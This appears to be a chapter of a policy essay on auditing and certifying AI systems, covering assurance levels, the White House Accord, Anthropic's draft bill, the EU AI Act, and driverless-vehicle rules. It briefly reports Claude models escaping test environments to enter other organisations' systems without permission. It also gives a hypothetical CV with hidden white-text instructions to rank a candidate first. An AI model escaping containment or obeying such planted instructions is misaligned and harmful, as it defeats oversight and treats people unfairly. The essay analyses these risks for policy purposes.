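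### Levels of assurance

Buyers and ministers need to know how much assurance a pass provides, whoever does the checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes a scale for this. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, now leads AVERI, an institute that promotes outside auditing of AI companies. The paper defines an audit as an outside party using non-public information to verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and to compare the developer's systems and practices with the relevant standards.

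Their scale has four AI Assurance Levels, which differ in how much access the auditor gets, how long the audit lasts, and how much the auditor has to take on trust.

Level 1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited time, much like the outside testing that developers already buy. The auditor can conclude that a model behaved as the company claims in the tests it ran, provided the company handed over the right model and honest documents. If the company withheld an embarrassing experiment, a level 1 auditor would probably never know.

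At levels 2 and 3, the auditor sees progressively more of the company's internal evidence and relies less on the company's word. The auditor can then assess not only how a model scored but also whether the company runs its safeguards as it says it does. For example, an auditor might establish that staff investigate the alarms raised by the monitoring software, which testing the model alone could not show.

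Level 4 is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. It is the only level at which the auditor can say with much confidence that the company is not hiding something that would change the verdict. Brundage and colleagues intend it to provide the sort of assurance that rival states would want before relying on a treaty. They recommend level 1 as the baseline for frontier developers in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

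For the hospital's medicine-ordering agent, a level 1 audit of version 2.3 might be enough, since the payment system limits the damage if the auditor has missed something. The same level of audit would be weak evidence that a developer has kept control of a much more capable model inside its own laboratory, where most of the evidence comes from the company's own records. A certificate that does not state the level encourages readers to assume the audit was more thorough than it was.

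Some companies have begun to offer deeper access. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says that Anthropic, the company he heads, now works with embedded evaluators, outsiders who have access like an employee's. They can find documents that nobody chose to show them, which an auditor who sees only what the company has prepared cannot. Anthropic made the arrangement voluntarily, though, and could end it. Amodei wants legislation to include embedded evaluators as well as testing and auditing.

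### The White House Accord

The American government turned to outside auditors on 29 September 2026, when President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the company signatories as Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Jensen Huang (Nvidia) and Elon Musk (xAI, part of SpaceX). Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

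The text runs to a single page, with another for the signatures. Companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether the company fixes the problems they reveal
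- an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them

Companies should also make sure that their models do not hack into systems or enter them in unintended ways. Anthropic recently reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents.

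The signatories put dates to these promises at a meeting with the administration's AI task force in early December. Stan sets them out from the White House's statement:

| What each company has agreed to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up a team of its own to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Make public a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
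| Adopt its own minimum standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent board members to check that it is keeping its promises | 31 January 2027 |

Oddly, each company has to hire its auditor a month before it must have minimum standards for the auditor to apply. Each company also sets its own standards, so a developer with modest standards could satisfy its auditor more easily than one with strict ones. But the signatories agreed to meet regularly to establish common standards, which might eventually make the companies' standards more alike.

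The Accord does not say when the auditors must finish, and Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that it carries no penalty for missing a deadline. It also does not make release depend on the audit's result. A company could hire an auditor on 30 December, release a model on 2 January and receive the audit in the summer without breaking any of its promises.

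The Accord therefore provides for certifiers of a sort but not for public supervision. The government does not license the auditors, set their goals or check their work. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises him on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Amodei called the pact only "a start", and its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

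Even so, the Accord could make later regulation easier. Six large customers will now be paying for audits, which gives auditing firms a reason to hire and train people. If a legislature later made audits compulsory, trained auditors would already be available. By then, however, the firms' only clients will have been the companies they audit.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Two and a half weeks after the signing, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft angered AI safety advocates more than it angered opponents of regulation.

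The draft would require frontier developers to have their systems periodically assessed by outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Draft AI Safety Bill Pitched to Congress* (2026), which summarises Politico's report, says developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the results. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of a kind named in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing their assessment, even if they had seen the danger earlier.

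The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, so an agent likely to kill 40 hospital patients would fall below the threshold. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators under Anthropic's draft bill would need no licence and could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that they would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point". Hadfield and Clark's licences were meant to prevent this kind of competition, and Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which circulated the draft. The Commerce Department could not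 fix this later, because the draft never allows it to set standards for evaluators or define a safe model.

To stop a release, the department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from the evaluators' findings. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the bill made him "viscerally angry". He objects that the draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model on the market.

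The draft would also override state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53 and its counterparts in New York and Illinois, and would prevent state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Since the department could not write standards either, only Congress could tighten the rules. However, Hashim considers the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI systems that do AI research.

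Anthropic's own policy framework, published in June 2026, was stricter than the bill. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the framework called for evaluators with no financial ties to the developer, and for a system of rating and assigning evaluators so that developers could not choose the most lenient. A company spokesperson said in October that the bill represented the framework's proposals, but the bill lets evaluators certify themselves, which seems inconsistent with those proposals.

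Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to critics of the company's draft bill in a statement that Mowshowitz (2026) reprints with objections in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the company had shared the text with a few offices that wanted to know what its ideas would look like as a bill, and that it left out some things Anthropic would like to see in law. He promised to revise the clause on state laws so that states kept an important role, including over standards for evaluators. He said the thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people came from California law, but that it was probably time to reconsider them.

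Cimino defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and open to abuse, so a judge should apply a meaningful standard, as judges do for urgent workplace dangers. He added that the bill would leave export controls and other national security powers intact. Anthropic had reason to worry about abuse because its models had been placed under export controls that summer.

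Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks the comparison with workplaces works against Anthropic. Under the workplace safety law, officials can obtain a temporary order without notifying the employer, and the case is argued afterwards. He wants officials to be able to stop an AI model in the same way, with the developer then able to challenge the decision quickly in court. A mistaken order would cost the developer some weeks of sales, whereas some of the harm from wrongly allowing a model to stay in use would be permanent. He also points out that an evaluator chosen by the developer may be the government's only source of information from inside the company, which would make it hard for officials to win a case before a judge who owed them no deference.

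Mowshowitz has the stronger argument here, since a prompt appeal would give a company much the same protection. But the critics are only partly right that the draft would make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. That is true for the states, which would lose powers, but the federal government would keep the tools it used in the summer and gain a weak new one.

Amodei later said, on 7 December, that he had not read the text and that his team had gone beyond its task, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). The Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技 printed a translation of the same statement in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏* (2026). In it, he conceded that the clause on state laws was too broad and wrote that Anthropic would support compulsory testing and audits, as well as federal rules that served mainly as a minimum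 for the states to build on.

A stricter proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months. It has put Anthropic at odds with Google and OpenAI, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Leading companies now release new models roughly every four months, so an evaluator on that schedule could still miss the weeks before a release, when its findings would be most useful.

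## The case for certifying each use rather than each model

Most of the American bills require tests of the model, regardless of how customers later use it. Supporters of use-based certification would certify a product for a specific purpose, because the harm a system can do depends on where it is used. If a model drafting a hospital's newsletter gets one sentence in fifty wrong, the hospital can print a correction, but the same error rate would be intolerable in a system that set insulin doses. An assessor who examines only the model cannot decide which error rate to accept.

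France, Germany and Italy took this position in November 2023, late in the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In a joint paper, they argued that the risk lies in AI's applications rather than the technology itself, and that developers of the underlying models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. IBM had given the US Senate similar advice that May.

An assessor who certifies a use can also count safeguards outside the model, such as a payment system that refuses orders to unknown suppliers. Governments can rely on regulators who already know the field, since someone who inspects medical devices has a fair idea of how much a false alarm disrupts a busy ward. And a company whose chatbot suggests recipes can avoid checks meant for riskier uses.

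The case for certifying each use is weakest for dangers that exist however the model is used. Such certification does not cover a terrorist who gets a general-purpose model to explain how to grow a pathogen, or a thief who copies the model's weights. The EU's AI Act regulates both uses and models, though most of its requirements apply to uses.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

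The Act puts most of the work on the provider, the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. The provider first classifies the system. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, as many medical devices do. It is also high-risk if its purpose appears on a list of uses in eight areas, including education, employment, credit, policing and border control.

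Suppose the hospital buys a second agent to rank applications for nursing jobs and invite the best candidates to interview. Recruitment is on the list, so this agent is high-risk, but the agent that orders medicines appears not to be. The list covers the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity but not of drugs, and stock-control software isn't normally a medical device because it makes no decision about a particular patient. The Act therefore requires a full assessment of the recruitment agent because it might treat an applicant unfairly, but almost nothing of the ordering agent, even though it might leave a ward without insulin. The Commission can add uses within the eight areas, but adding a ninth area would take new legislation.

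A provider can argue that a listed system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must then write down its reasons and register the system. A listed system that profiles people, as the recruitment agent does, always counts as high-risk.

Risk management comes next and continues for as long as the system is in use. The provider identifies the foreseeable risks, estimates them for normal use and likely misuse, reduces them, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. For example, the recruitment agent might mark down nurses who trained abroad. It might also follow an instruction to rank a candidate first, hidden in the candidate's CV as white text on a white background.

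The provider must test the system before selling it, against measures and thresholds set in advance to suit its purpose. The Act sets no numerical thresholds, whereas China's standard for chatbots does, so the recruitment agent's provider decides how large a gap between the success rates of men and women would count as a failure. The Act also requires resistance to attacks such as poisoned training data and deceptive inputs, but it doesn't require providers of high-risk systems to hire a red team.

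The provider then compiles a technical file on the system's design, data and test results. It also needs a quality management system, meaning written procedures for designing, checking and repairing its products. The agent must log events automatically and come with instructions for the hospital, whose staff must be able to oversee and stop it.

The provider then carries out or commissions the conformity assessment, signs a declaration that the system complies, and affixes the CE marking. For most of the listed uses, it also registers the system in a public EU database.

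After the sale, the provider monitors how the system performs and reports serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, or within 10 if the system may have caused a death. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, three months before the duties begin for listed uses.

### When a notified body is needed

For seven of the eight areas on the list, the provider checks its own quality system and technical file against the Act, and no outsider looks at either before the system goes on sale. The recruitment agent's provider could complete this assessment without showing anyone a test result.

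Biometric systems are the exception. The provider of a face-recognition system, for example, may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or equivalent specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, an assessor that a member state has designated. Harmonised standards are technical rules that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, and a company that follows them is legally presumed to comply.

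Systems in regulated products follow the procedure in the product's own law. Where that law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards assess their own products, they can still do so if they also apply standards covering all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, makes clear that adding a high-risk AI component doesn't by itself require a manufacturer to use a notified body.

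When a notified body does take part, it can see the training and test data, demand further tests, and run its own if the provider's are unsatisfactory. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the trained model, including its parameters. On paper, that is deeper access than most private auditors of frontier models get, although under the Act this applies to only a small share of high-risk systems.

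Under the July amendments, the Commission's AI Office handles any compulsory outside assessment when the same company develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it. The Office entrusts the work to notified bodies. But the amendments exclude regulated products from this arrangement, so in practice it covers little beyond biometric systems.

They also take machinery, including most industrial robots, out of the Act's ordinary assessment. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the separate law on machinery, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. Robot makers will then follow one procedure instead of two, but nobody will know exactly what the requirements are until the Commission writes them.

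### Later dates and late standards

The duties on high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. They were due to start in August 2026, but the amending regulation postponed them days before the deadline.

| Rules | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the list of uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
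| At least one national regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The European Union gave late technical standards as a main reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities. The Commission had asked for the standards in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. No draft reached public consultation until October 2025, when one on quality management did. The amendments also require the Commission to request further standards that would let a manufacturer comply with the AI Act and the law covering its product at the same time.

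A company can follow the Act without harmonised standards, but it must decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy or an "acceptable" risk means and defend that decision later. Vague requirements matter more here than they would under government approval, because for most listed uses only the provider assesses compliance before sale.

A provider that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the new date can keep selling identical units without a conformity assessment until it significantly changes the design. This exemption may last for years if the product rarely changes, but an agent whose developer replaces the underlying model every few months would soon lose it. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

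### Regulatory sandboxes and tests on the public

A developer can test an AI system in its own laboratory without falling under the AI Act. The consolidated text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, but not tests in real-world conditions. A company can run those tests in a regulatory sandbox or under Article 60.

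In a regulatory sandbox, the authority supervises the trial and can halt it if a serious risk has no remedy. The company remains liable for any damage to others, but it will not face administrative fines under the Act if it keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith.

At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the company did and what the trial found. Assessors and market authorities must take the report "positively into account", with the aim of speeding up the conformity assessment to a reasonable extent. The report doesn't replace that assessment or give the company a right to sell. A developer that assesses itself gains less from the report because it has no notified body to persuade, but the report would still be useful evidence if an authority later questioned the product.

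Under the July amendments, the AI Office may also open a sandbox at EU level for systems whose provider developed the underlying general-purpose model.

Article 60 covers tests outside a sandbox. The provider must register the test and submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale. If the authority hasn't replied within 30 days, the provider can go ahead, unless national law rules out approval by silence. A test may last six months, and the provider can extend it by another six by notifying the authority and explaining why.

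People must give informed consent before the system is tested on them. For the recruitment agent, the provider would have to tell applicants what the trial is for, how long it lasts and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. Applicants could withdraw at any time without giving a reason and have their data deleted. The police can test without consent if asking for it would defeat the purpose of the test, but then neither the test nor its outcome may harm the people concerned.

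Qualified staff must oversee the trial, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. The hospital can withdraw a rejection letter, but an agent's payment to a stranger or publication of a patient's records would be hard to reverse. A lawful trial might therefore have to exclude the actions that most need testing.

Until July, Article 60 applied only to the listed uses. It now also covers many regulated products, and a new Article 60a lets member states set up similar trials for vehicles, aircraft and machinery. Most of Article 60's conditions also apply under Article 60a, but the one on reversal does not, presumably because physical effects such as collisions cannot be reversed.

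### The separate duty to test models

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. Its heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in S. 2938, and the Commission can designate others.

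The provider must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, expressly including adversarial testing. It must also assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft. The Act therefore requires red-teaming of the model but not of the recruitment agent built on it.

No authority has to approve the results before release. But the Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines. A code of practice from July 2025 provides more detail. Its signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, promise to send the Commission a report on a model's risks around the time of release. Meta refused to sign. According to the amending regulation, codes of this kind have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company complies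 with the law.

These duties partly answer the objection that use-based rules miss dangers inherent in a model. They also help the recruitment agent's provider, which probably cannot inspect the model's weights and needs the model's developer to explain the known weaknesses. From December 2027, the two companies will also have to agree in writing what information and technical access the provider gets, and under the July amendments a breach of that duty can lead to a fine.

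A model that passes its own tests may behave badly once someone gives it tools and a job. The model's developer doesn't know a hospital's recruitment rules, and the agent's provider may not know what the developer left untested.

### Agents without a fixed purpose

The scheme depends on knowing what a system is for. The Act defines a system's intended purpose as the use its provider intends, as set out in the instructions, advertising and technical file. A recruitment agent has a clear purpose, but the provider of an office agent that can "handle any task on your computer" has not stated one, and so can hardly set test thresholds for it.

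Suppose a provider sells an office agent of this kind under terms that forbid its use in recruitment, and a hospital manager asks it to sort nurses' job applications anyway. The hospital has changed the system's purpose to a high-risk one, so under Article 25 it takes on the provider's duties, including the conformity assessment. The original provider would normally have to supply documentation and technical help, but not if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. The hospital would then have to assess a system whose inner workings it has no right to see.

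An agent may also begin a high-risk use that no person chose. A manager might tell the agent to "sort out staffing on ward 6", and the agent might find the folder and rank the applicants without being told to. The hospital would probably still be legally responsible, but nobody there would have decided on the use, so there would have been no decision point at which to assess it.

The Commission considers agents to be AI systems, which settles whether the rules apply, but it has said little to help providers describe an open-ended purpose. In July, the European Union added "Agentic AI" to the Act, under "other emerging AI technologies" in a list of codes that define what each notified body is competent to assess. The entry might help a medical-device maker find an assessor who understands agents, but it does not affect the many providers who assess themselves.

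A provider could solve most of the problem by making its agent less general. It could sell the agent in separate roles, each with its own tools, permissions and tests, and block access to job applications in every role except recruitment. These limits work only if the software enforces them, because terms of use won't stop an agent from opening a folder. But many customers want an agent because they don't have to say in advance what it will do.

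### Automated vehicles

Driving suits approval by use much better. It is one job, millions of people do it well enough to serve as a benchmark, and a regulator can limit it to certain roads, speeds and weather. Engineers call these limits the vehicle's operational design domain, which is much the same as an operating envelope.

Under Europe's type approval system, an authority must examine and approve each type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, as the law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains. Since 2022, EU law has let makers of driverless vehicles bypass some of the usual approval rules for specific uses if they register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type a year.

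In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted the cap for the first of these uses, automated valet parking, in which a car leaves its driver at a drop-off point and finds its own space. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h. Testers place an obstacle in its path in awkward spots, such as behind a curve, at the foot of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop, then continue once they remove it. The approval authority sets the pass marks and can demand extra scenarios.

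The manufacturer specifies the size of the obstacle, which represents the smallest vulnerable road user that the car can detect. If an authority accepted too large an obstacle, it could pass a car that fails to notice a toddler. Even a test this specific depends on someone checking the manufacturer's assumptions.

#### The United Nations rules

In June, the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which also sets vehicle rules for many countries outside Europe, agreed on worldwide requirements for automated driving. Manufacturers need an audited safety management system, credible test methods, a data recorder in the vehicle and continuous monitoring after sale, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must also show that the system drives at least as well as a competent human.

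One of the two texts is a regulation for countries that use type approval and recognise each other's approvals. The other is a global technical regulation, which also suits countries where manufacturers self-certify. Each country has to turn this second text into domestic law, and Sidley thinks the United States almost certainly won't.

The type-approval regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. The United Nations (2026) gave them six months to do so in a notice of 30 July. UN News had expected the rules, including this regulation, to take effect within about a month.

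The technical regulation contains few hard numbers. The draft that Sidley analysed requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" (ADS stands for automated driving system), but it sets no maximum crash rate. Instead, the manufacturer presents a safety case for a stated operational design domain, and the authority can audit it or order more tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, a co-chair of the drafting group said both texts rely more on safety cases, safety management and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Vehicle regulators chose this approach despite decades of experience with crash testing, so a simple test for software agents is probably a long way off.

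China has gone ahead with its own compulsory national standard. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

#### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 adds two stages to type approval. An approved vehicle also needs the government's authorisation to drive itself, which the government may grant only if the vehicle can travel "safely and legally" without a person controlling or monitoring it. Once it is on the road, a regulator watches its safety record and can impose sanctions.

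In June, the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) opened a consultation on the principles for judging whether a vehicle is safe. The Act requires these principles to aim for a level of safety at least equal to that of careful and competent human drivers. The department proposed to set the standard at exactly that level. Some respondents to an earlier call for evidence had wanted a higher standard, but manufacturers replied that nobody had defined one or could measure it. The department also feared that going beyond the UN rules would delay vehicles that could save lives.

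It proposes judging a vehicle much as a driving examiner would, by how it controls its speed, anticipates hazards, obeys traffic rules, deals with other road users and adapts to conditions. The vehicle must also operate only in the places, and use only the capabilities, it is authorised for. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a similar benchmark for automated lane-keeping, which is a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners.

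The department reasons that the roads will be safer overall if vehicles behave like careful drivers. That is plausible, but an examiner's checklist reflects the mistakes people make, so a car could pass every item and still brake for a picture of a pedestrian on the back of a bus. The Act provides some protection by requiring ministers to assess the performance of the whole fleet every year.

Most of this system isn't running yet. According to the law firm CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*, full implementation, including authorisation, is expected in the second half of 2027. Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* records that permits for driverless passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, when the relevant part of the Act took effect.

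On 3 September, Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying passengers in London's first robotaxis, which drive themselves while a licensed driver sits at the wheel. Transport for London had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial (Nordqvist, 2026, *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*). The cars have ordinary private-hire licences, which legally require a human driver (Popa, 2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*).

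A taxi-like service would need a permit and Transport for London's consent to remove the driver. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) treats road danger, congestion, access for disabled passengers, personal safety inside the car and dealings with the emergency services as criteria for consent. A service whose cars never hit anyone could still be refused consent if they blocked ambulances or left wheelchair users at the kerb.

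## The case against a mandatory check before release

Opponents of a mandatory check before release argue that it would impose real costs in return for doubtful protection. A regulator can judge a self-driving car against a careful human driver, but they say nobody has a comparable benchmark for a general-purpose model. Although most of them accept that the dangers exist, they would let companies release their models, watch how people use them, and make the companies pay for any harm.

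### Poor tests written into law

Lyons (2026) rejects the comparison with drug approval in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that a drug's chemistry is fixed, so its risks are bounded and trials can measure them. A language model's behaviour depends on billions of parameters and an almost endless range of inputs, so nobody can list its possible failures in advance, let alone say how likely they are. He concludes that certifying such a model gives the public at most a false sense of security.

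A legally required test may also draw effort away from better tests. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk*, an essay on an internet forum, includes a short story about Alice, a safety researcher who wants to keep investigating a strange new model. Her manager tells her that her job is to get models past the official standard, which Congress wrote before anyone had invented the technique that worries her. Real companies also have a limited number of safety researchers, and those who run compulsory tests have less time to look for new dangers.

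*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examines whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are feasible. The accompanying Stanford HAI policy brief, *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, says that licensing would need a dedicated agency and clear criteria or testing standards, which could take years to establish. It adds that many of its concerns about licensing also apply to the other three options, so it gives only limited support to replacing licences with disclosure.

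Legislators can avoid writing a fixed test into law by requiring developers to use the best current methods and letting a technical body revise them. The EU's AI Act does this for the most capable models. But the requirement is vague, so a developer can't be sure in advance what will satisfy the authorities.

Lyons's main example also weakens his argument. He praises Anthropic for discovering through in-house tests that its Mythos model could find and exploit security holes in software, and for holding it back. If a company can find a danger of that size before release, a law could require every company with a similar model to look for it. His objection is strong against a certificate that a model is safe in general, but much weaker against compulsory tests for specific dangers.

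### The cost of delay

Holding back a useful product can also hurt people. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) points out that a model like Mythos can help hospitals, banks and utilities find and fix security flaws in their own systems. Criminals can use the same ability to break in. A regulator that delays the model protects some hospitals from attack but leaves others with flaws they could have fixed.

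Regulators also have a reason to be too slow. If an agency approves a product that kills people, newspapers will name the victims, but nobody can identify the people who die because it delayed a product that would have saved just as many.

The best measurements of the effects of mandatory checks come from medicine. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the stricter American drug law of 1962 had cut the flow of new drugs by more than half. Drug discovery also slowed in Britain in those years, so the law probably doesn't explain the whole fall. Better evidence came after 1992, when Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to pay for more reviewers and the agency accepted deadlines in return. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that quicker approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs later withdrawn as unsafe at 56,000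 years at most.

Those figures are evidence for a faster check over a slow one, but they don't show what would happen without a check. Deadlines also have drawbacks. Daniel Carpenter, a historian of the FDA, and his colleagues found that drugs approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs.

The evidence from medicine applies only partly to AI. Drug reviews used to take years, whereas the Senate bills of 2026 would require 21 or 45 days. A patient waiting for a new drug may have no other treatment, but someone waiting for a new model can usually keep using the last one. The medical studies also measure harms that stop when doctors stop prescribing a drug, while criminals can keep copying a model once it is published.

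Medical devices may be a closer parallel because their technology changes faster. The economist Ariel Stern found in 2017 that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months longer in American approval than later devices of that kind. Technical novelty explained little of the delay, but approval became much quicker once the FDA published objective guidelines. A new AI regulator without published tests would probably be slow at first, even with excellent staff.

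Opponents of approval also worry about competition from China. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), an analysis by a risk intelligence company, warned that American limits on releases could hand Chinese rivals a victory, and Cruz called AI a race with China when he blocked Warner's bill. Whether this forecast holds depends on how long a check would delay releases compared with the length of the American lead. Chinese developers must also pass a check before offering a chatbot to the public in China, though not before selling a model abroad.

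### Compliance costs and competition

A company pays much of the cost of compliance once, however much it sells. Lyons argues that OpenAI and Anthropic can afford this cost far more easily than a start-up. He notes that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. A large company may sincerely want safety rules and still gain from them. Stanford HAI adds that licensing could impede useful safety research by people with fewer resources.

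In 2021, the European Commission estimated that under its AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that cost €170,000 to build would spend €6,000 to €7,000 on meeting the requirements and another €3,000 to €7,500 on verification. But the study behind the estimate found that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

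A start-up with one product could therefore spend more on its quality system than on the product. A company with a hundred products could use the same system for all of them, at €1,930 to €3,300 per product. These figures are forecasts from before the Act was final, and many medical device makers already have a quality system. The forecasts still support the claim that fixed costs favour large firms, at least for rules that cover ordinary business software.

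The claim is weaker for rules that cover only frontier models. Reaching the training threshold in S. 2938 would take 10,000 chips almost four months and cost about $56 million at a rental price of $2 per chip per hour. Tests costing $1 million would add less than 2 per cent. Delay could cost a young company more than the tests. If it spends $5 million a month and cannot sell its first model during a 45-day review, it needs another $7.5 million from investors. And as computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will apply to smaller companies.

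A mandatory check is hardest to apply to open models. A university group that publishes a model's weights may earn nothing from them, and hundreds of other people may then produce modified versions. If each significant modification needs approval, most of them will give up. The AI Act partly addresses this by exempting free and open-source models from some paperwork, unless they pose systemic risk. Legislators cannot safely exempt the most capable open models from all requirements, because developers cannot recall a model once they have published its weights.

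### Liability and monitored use

Lyons wants to rely on courts for much of AI oversight because lawsuits over real injuries reveal which capabilities, uses and design choices cause harm, and companies can build standards from that experience. Suppose the hospital's ordering agent misreads a supplier's note and a ward runs out of insulin. A lawsuit would establish what the agent read, who had set its limits, and whether a cheap safeguard would have prevented the mistake. Other developers could then add the safeguard, and insurers could charge more to those who did not.

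A company can learn from use without waiting for an injury by releasing a model to a few customers, watching the logs, and widening access as it fixes problems. Anthropic began this way with Mythos, giving Amazon, Google and a few other companies access through Project Glasswing. The hospital might likewise learn more about its suppliers from three months on one ward than from a simulated decade.

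There is some evidence that liability can replace a check. The economist Parker Rogers studied types of medical device that the FDA had moved into categories with lighter controls. More firms entered those markets, inventions increased, and serious injuries and deaths from defective devices did not measurably rise, and fell for some types. Rogers suggests that companies became more careful because they were more exposed to lawsuits, since American law shields makers of the most strictly approved devices from many claims. Congress could unintentionally weaken this incentive for AI developers if it gave them immunity for any model that passed a federal test.

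But the FDA relaxed its controls on devices it already understood, and whose makers could usually afford to compensate the people they injured. Liability works much less well when the damages could exceed a company's assets.

Suppose a company worth $10 billion has a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, so society would want the company to spend up to that much to remove the risk. But the company can lose only the $10 billion it has, so its own expected loss is $10 million. If it cares only about money, it would refuse to spend even $11 million to remove the risk.

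Supporters of liability have proposed requiring developers to buy insurance, but insurers can also go bankrupt and would probably cap the cover well below $1 trillion. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, suggests that courts award extra damages when a small accident could easily have been a catastrophe, so that the company pays for the larger risk while it still has money. This works only if small accidents happen first and courts can estimate how much worse they might have been.

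Some disasters may give no such warning. Kolt (2024) argues that AI capabilities can emerge suddenly and lead to harm in unexpected contexts. Lawsuits are also slow. A case that takes three years may end with a finding about a model that its developer replaced long ago. If the parties settle confidentially, nobody else learns what went wrong.

Liability is therefore a reasonable substitute for approval where failures are frequent and whoever is liable can pay for them, as would be true of most of the ordering agent's failures. It cannot replace approval for a model that might help someone start an epidemic.

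### Disclosure in California and New York

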